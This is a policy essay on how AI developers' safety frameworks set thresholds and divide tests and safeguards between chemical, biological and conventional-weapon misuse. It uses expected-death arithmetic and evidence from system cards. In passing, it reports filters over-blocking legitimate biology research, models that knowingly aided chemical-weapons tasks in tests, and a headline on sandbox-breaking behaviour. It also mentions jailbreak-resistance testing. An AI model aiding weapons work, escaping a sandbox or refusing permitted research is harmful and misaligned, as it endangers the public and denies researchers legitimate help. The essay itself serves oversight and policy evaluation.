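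A cut-off based on total expected deaths per year would avoid much of this. Suppose a law covered any kind of attack for which AI adds at least 50 expected deaths a year. If AI multiplied chemical deaths by five, chemical attacks would qualify on the middle and high baselines but not on the low one. Epidemics that kill 2.5 million people would qualify if AI raised their yearly probability by at least one in 50,000. On most of the estimates so far, a developer would have to address both chemical attacks and epidemics.

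Legislators have practical reasons to prefer cut-offs based on single events. A court can establish that 60 people died in an attack, but nobody can observe expected deaths, and estimates for biological attacks differ a thousandfold. A rule that counted every poisoning might also apply to ordinary search engines. OpenAI and Meta both say that other policies cover less severe misuse, so harms below a cut-off aren't necessarily ignored. But developers promise their most demanding tests and safeguards in their safety frameworks, so risks outside the frameworks will probably get weaker ones.

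### Severity without probability

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Several criteria concern risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. One of these is whether the company states its risk tolerance as a number for severity multiplied by a number for probability, and all twelve frameworks scored zero on it.

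An easier criterion requires only a scenario described in words with a numerical probability attached. OpenAI, Meta and Magic, a smaller developer, each scored 10 percent, and the other nine scored zero. OpenAI received credit for putting numbers on severe harm, but the reviewers could not tell what probability of such harm it would accept. Meta received credit for saying that it hoped to quantify risks. xAI scored zero because its figure of a hundred deaths had no probability attached.

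The review's example of a good risk tolerance is less than a 1 percent chance of more than 500 million dollars in economic damage a year. Stelling and colleagues describe this as probability times severity, but it is a limit on the chance of exceeding a given loss, like one point on an FN curve. It would allow 400 million dollars of damage every year. Adding a probability to a cut-off improves it but doesn't make it a measure of expected harm.

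Some developers consider likelihood, but they mostly describe it in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm" in its definition of systemic risk. Anthropic's policy, according to Anterola and colleagues, calls for a compelling argument that there is "no significant increase in likelihood" of individuals or small teams causing catastrophic harm. It is unclear from either phrase whether a rise of 0.01 percentage points in annual probability would be material or significant. For an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people, that rise would add 250 expected deaths a year, about twice the 124 in the high chemical estimate.

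Google's framework comes closest to using the historical record. When Google decides whether its safeguards are good enough, it may consider how often related events have happened and how severe they were. If the data suggest that people are likely to attempt misuse, the safeguards have to be stronger. This would be a reason for stronger safeguards against chemical weapons than their severity alone suggests. But the framework gives no rule for how much frequency should count.

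Two developers with low overall scores do better at considering both the likelihood and severity of harms. Cohere came last in the review, with 8 percent, but had the highest score (75 percent) for giving priority to risks that are both severe and probable. It rates the likelihood and severity of harms on a scale from low to very high. NVIDIA multiplies a risk's likelihood, severity and observability, but the reviewers saw no sign that it applies this method to specific attack scenarios.

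The review predates the 2026 versions of Google's and Meta's frameworks, but both still describe severity in words.

### Two kinds of weapon under one threshold

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all name chemical weapons in their frameworks, but none has a threshold for chemical weapons alone. CB-1 and CB-2 cover both chemical and biological weapons. Both of Google's levels group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. The first two of Meta's three outcomes in this area cover both chemical and biological weapons, while the third, the development of weapons with novel capabilities, covers only biological weapons.

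OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability covers meaningful help that lets novices create "known biological or chemical threats". It compares a model with the tools people had in 2021, so the model's help counts even if other AI systems have provided the same help since then. Because of the "or", help with chemical threats alone should be enough to cross the threshold. But hardly any chemical attack would meet the company's definition of severe harm. If staff use that definition to interpret "threats", they may not count help with the kind of chemical attack that terrorists actually carry out.

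Developers' testing treats chemical and biological weapons less evenly than the wording of their frameworks does. Meta's one worked example of a numerical standard for its safeguards uses a test of questions about biological weapons. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time, and at least 40 percent of the time when testers use common tricks to get round the safeguards. Meta gives no matching figure for chemical weapons and does not explain how a 40 percent success rate against such tricks relates to a number of deaths.

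The proposal by Anterola and colleagues for common limits has the same imbalance. They group the joint chemical and biological thresholds under "biorisk", then use only biological examples for every stage of their attack model. They explain that such scenarios are usually framed as mass-casualty events from infectious agents. A shared minimum standard based on that model would leave out chemical attacks, even though the company thresholds it is supposed to harmonise include them.

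The frameworks give few direct reasons for putting biology first. OpenAI wants to match its attention to the magnitude of harm, which favours biology because only an epidemic is likely to cause harm on the largest scale. Google recommends strong protection against theft because defences against "certain CBRN threats" are hard to build, but it doesn't say which threats. Meta says it has not yet listed nuclear weapons because the main obstacle is getting the materials, not the expert knowledge that AI could supply. Meta doesn't make this argument about chemical weapons, but some specialists cited by the Congressional Research Service would, because they think mass casualties require large volumes of chemicals.

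OpenAI and Google give reasons based on how bad an attack could be or how hard it would be to defend against, not how often one is likely to happen. Meta, however, says it usually prioritizes safeguards on the topics most likely to lead to real-world risk. Judging by the historical record, chemical attacks are more likely than biological ones.

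## Dividing tests and safeguards between chemical and biological misuse

Even if AI adds 100 times as many expected deaths through biological attacks as through chemical ones, biology shouldn't automatically get all of a developer's money, or even 100 times as much. What matters is how much harm each test or safeguard prevents for its cost:

harm prevented per unit of cost = (added harm × share of it that the safeguard prevents) ÷ cost

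### A cheap safeguard and an expensive one

Suppose AI adds 10,000 expected deaths a year through biological attacks and 100 through chemical ones (all the numbers in this example are invented). A developer already has a good filter against biological misuse and is considering three projects.

| Project | Cost | Share of harm prevented | Deaths prevented a year | Deaths prevented per $1 million |
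|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the biological filter further | $5 million | 0.5% of biological | 50 | 10 |
| Extend the filter to chemical requests | $0.5 million | 20% of chemical | 20 | 40 |
| Set up a chemical monitoring team | $5 million | 20% of chemical | 20 | 4 |

The chemical risk is a hundredth of the biological one, so a chemical project prevents more expected harm per dollar than the biological project only if it prevents more than 100 times as large a share of its risk. Extending the filter prevents 400 times as large a share per dollar, so it should come first. The monitoring team prevents only 40 times as large a share, so it should wait until after the biological project. A developer who divided a $5.5 million budget in proportion to the two risks would give chemical projects about $54,000, a ninth of what the filter extension costs.

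The order of projects depends on what the developer has already done. If it has no biological filter, the first $5 million spent on one might prevent half of the biological harm, or 1,000 deaths per million dollars, so both chemical projects should wait.

The priorities also depend on the ratio of biological to chemical risk, which nobody knows well. If everything else stays the same, extending the filter comes first unless biological risk is more than 400 times chemical risk. Righetti's estimates gave ratios of 97 and about 560, which fall on opposite sides of that threshold. If the ratio were only 10, even the monitoring team would come before further work on biology.

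Besides costing money, filters block legitimate work. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. In August 2026 it cut the blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, but still barred work such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Biology blocks fell by about another 40 percent between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If the newer safeguards are just as robust, as Anthropic says, the extra blocks inconvenienced researchers without preventing any harm.

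No developer seems to have published a similar figure for chemistry. False alarms could be common there too, since industry uses so many hazardous chemicals, as Hoette points out.

### Hersman and Nelson's case for rebalancing

In February 2026, Hersman and Nelson argued that AI safety work focuses too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist". They also argued that tests for pandemic risk are a poor guide to chemical risk, and that someone who plots a chemical attack may later attempt a biological one. Readers can check some of this in system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models.

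#### The lone attacker with a virus

Developers and some governments give the most attention to biology. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Some of that money is for developing medicines and vaccines rather than safeguards.

The claim about lone attackers is less accurate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, respectively. Its CB-1 threshold includes groups as well as individuals, and CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams that would otherwise have to recruit a world-leading specialist. OpenAI's thresholds also cover novices and experts.

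Anthropic has also justified its biology safeguards by citing an American intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. In September 2026 it said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Developers are therefore considering threats beyond untrained people acting alone, though they still focus mainly on biology.

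#### Biological tests as a substitute for chemical ones

OpenAI's system cards are the best evidence for Hersman and Nelson's argument. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists ten tests in its joint biological and chemical category, all about biology, including two that OpenAI is retiring. OpenAI says it prioritizes biological tests because biological threats could be more severe, and that it uses them as indicators for the whole category, but it doesn't mention frequency in this explanation. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published in October, lists eight tests in the same category, and these are also all biological. OpenAI did test that model on medicinal chemistry, but as a beneficial capability.

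The lack of chemical tests probably made little difference to Astra's current rating. Astra scored above OpenAI's markers on three of the four biological tests for "High" capability, so the company treats it as High for both kinds of weapon. A chemical test could have changed the rating only by showing "Critical" capability, the next level up. Relying on biological tests alone would be more misleading for a model that was weak in biology but strong in chemistry.

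They also can't show how well a model's safeguards work against chemical misuse. OpenAI tests Astra against a fixed set of prompts designed to trick it into giving harmful help. The prompts cover biology, violence and cybersecurity, but OpenAI doesn't list chemistry as a separate subject.

Anthropic reports slightly more about chemistry. It asked experts to develop attack scenarios using a version of the model without safeguards. The experts then rated the model's help from 0 (no better than textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). Two of the three chemistry experts rated it 3 (comparable to a knowledgeable specialist), and the third rated it 0. The biology experts' median rating was 2.

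The median chemistry score was therefore higher than the biology score, which fits the claim that a model's score in one field is a poor guide to its score in the other. But three experts are far too few to establish this. If one of the two favourable experts had agreed with the third, the chemistry median would have been 0. All of Anthropic's automated tests are about biology, so they can't help settle the disagreement.

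In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers also thought three chemistry experts were too few. They agreed that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but criticised Anthropic for disclosing no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although Anthropic had given outside testers access for other risks.

Hersman and Nelson's complaint that companies don't reveal whether their models could aid chemical attacks was slightly too strong even in February. Two days before their article appeared, Anthropic reported that two of its models knowingly supported efforts toward chemical weapons "in small ways" during tests, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). That result shows that the models sometimes help with harmful tasks, but not how useful their help would be to an attacker.

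#### Chemical plots as early warnings

Hersman and Nelson suggest that someone who explores a chemical or explosive attack with AI today may be rehearsing for a biological attack, but they give no examples. The case of Aum Shinrikyo partly supports this, because the cult ran chemical and biological programmes at the same time, so discovering one might have exposed the other. But it turned to sarin after its biological weapons failed, not as practice for them.

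Even a weak connection could matter, because an epidemic could kill so many people. Suppose that 1 percent of Righetti's baseline risk (a 0.15 percent yearly chance of 2.5 million deaths) comes from people who would first ask an AI system about chemical weapons, and that the developer and the police would stop all of them:

0.0015 × 0.01 × 2,500,000 = 37.5 deaths prevented a year

This is more than twice the 16 deaths a year in Binder's count of past attacks. The 1 percent is invented, and nobody would catch every such person, but early warning could be worth more than preventing the chemical attacks themselves. But this argument still depends on the tail of biological risk, not on how common chemical attacks are.

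The argument also favors monitoring over refusals. A person whose request is refused can try another model, and nobody learns of the plot unless someone reviews the request. OpenAI has trained Astra to be more cautious, on a broader range of topics, with users flagged as potentially high risk. If chemical requests can lead to such a flag, the same person could also face tighter biological safeguards.

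### If common attacks come first, so do guns and bombs

The main problem with an argument based on frequency is that chemical attacks are rare compared with shootings and bombings. In *Overlooking the obvious*, published in Breaking Defense in September 2026, Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, argued that AI developers should treat conventional threats as similarly important to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. His reason is that terrorists kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives.

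If "thousands" means 5,000, conventional terrorism kills about 300 times as many people as chemical attacks do in Binder's count. If AI increased deaths from conventional terrorism by only 2.5 percent, it would add about as many deaths a year as the high chemical estimate of 124. Tests and safeguards should therefore start with guns and bombs if the priority is the most common attacks, or with epidemics if the priority is the worst outcomes, rather than with chemical attacks.

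Hersman and Nelson avoid part of this problem because they also want separate tests for improvised explosives. But they call for more attention to "more probable" threats in general, and that would include guns, which they don't discuss.

There is already evidence that conventional attackers use AI. Brobst reports that Islamic State operatives have consulted AI about homemade bombs. He also cites the January 2025 Cybertruck bombing in Las Vegas, which law enforcement called the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device. These cases don't show that AI made the attacks deadlier.

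#### Does AI help poisoners more?

AI may help chemical attackers more than conventional ones, because making a chemical weapon takes more technical knowledge than shooting people. But the advantage would have to be enormous to make up for the difference in deaths. If AI increased chemical deaths by 42 percent, the figure borrowed earlier from a biology trial, it would add about seven deaths a year, as many as a 0.14 percent increase in conventional deaths would add.

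Brobst also thinks conventional attackers have a lot to learn. He compares the Boston Marathon bombing, which killed five by his count, to the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168, and attributes much of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics. If AI made one Boston-sized attack a year as deadly as Oklahoma City, it would add 163 deaths a year, more than the high chemical estimate. But two chosen examples can't show how often this would happen, and the Oklahoma City bombers had military training that a chatbot may not be able to replace.

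#### Do chemical attacks have a larger tail?

A chemical attack could kill more people than most conventional attacks, especially if it caused a large release from an industrial site. So far, however, the worst non-state chemical attack has killed 200 people, while the hijackers of September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 without chemical weapons. The argument for putting chemicals ahead of guns therefore depends on attacks that haven't happened yet. The same argument would put epidemics ahead of chemicals, because the worst epidemics could kill far more people.

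#### What safeguards can prevent

A safeguard against chemical misuse may prevent more harm for its cost than one against conventional weapons. Much of the information about conventional weapons is public, so blocking it might prevent few attacks. Suppose conventional weapons kill 5,000 people a year and AI adds 1 percent, or 50 deaths. A filter that costs $500,000 would have to prevent 40 percent of those 50 deaths to save as many lives per dollar as the chemical filter in the invented example.

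Brobst wants stronger safeguards on translating weapons manuals and designing replacement parts. He argues that people are more likely to use information when it is easy to get, even if it is already public. This is plausible, but he doesn't estimate how many attacks such safeguards would stop. He also proposes that developers work with police and intelligence agencies to identify suspicious accounts. This may be a better use of effort, since the same monitoring could cover bombings and chemical and biological attacks.

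### What an outsider would need to check

To judge whether a developer has divided its effort sensibly, an outsider needs the developer's record of how it made the decision as well as a list of its tests and safeguards. The last column of the table uses the invented example of the three projects.

| Item | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | What the developer is trying to reduce, and any extra weight for large events | Expected added deaths a year, with means for both risks and no extra weight |
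| Inputs | Attempts, success rates, deaths per attack and AI's effect on each, with ranges and sources; the cost and effect of each safeguard | 10,000 biological and 100 chemical deaths; extending the filter costs $0.5 million and prevents 20% of the chemical deaths |
| Break-even point | The value at which the decision would change | Extending the filter comes first until biological risk is 400 times chemical risk |
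| Evidence that would change the decision | A result, chosen in advance, and what the developer would then do | If AI adds more than 250 chemical deaths a year, fund the monitoring team before further biological work |

OpenAI cites potential severity as its reason for testing biology first, but gives no estimates or break-even point. Anthropic also appeals to severity, saying it focuses mainly on chemical and biological risks with catastrophic consequences.

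*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Developers would disclose what their tests measure, how they ran them and how the results affect decisions. A developer could presumably disclose all this about its biological tests without explaining why it had no chemical ones. Reports should therefore also include tests that the developer considered but decided not to run.

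#### Deciding in advance what would change the decision

OpenAI already sets numerical markers for biology. It counts a score of 31 percent on one virology test, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile achieves, as a sign of High capability. Astra scored 56 percent. The Astra card has no equivalent marker for chemistry.

Anthropic sets numerical markers for some biological tests too, but its decisions about CB-2 depend more on judgement. In November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's newest model fell short of CB-2, but complained that it was unclear what higher score would have changed the decision.

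Developers should also record why they change a threshold. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a new version of CB-2. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The definition in September's system card also contains no comparison with COVID-19, so a novel chemical weapon could now count. Without a record of such changes, an outsider can't tell whether a model stays below CB-2 because of its abilities or because of the new definition.

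#### Checking secret inputs

Some of the inputs can't be public. Hersman and Nelson point out that companies lack classified intelligence about attackers, while governments lack the companies' data on suspicious users. They propose partnerships in which people with security clearance could see both. These people could check the detailed inputs, while the developer could publish the measure, rough ranges and the break-even point. The outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 card also want an assessor to see all the non-public data behind Anthropic's decision and publish conclusions about the risk.

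Public tests could provide a further check if they reported chemistry separately. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a tracker with 17 benchmarks, which it funds itself and whose results are public. Its announcement lists chemical and biological risks as a single item. If the tracker gives only one score for both, a rise could come entirely from biology, and outsiders could not tell whether chemical misuse needed more attention.
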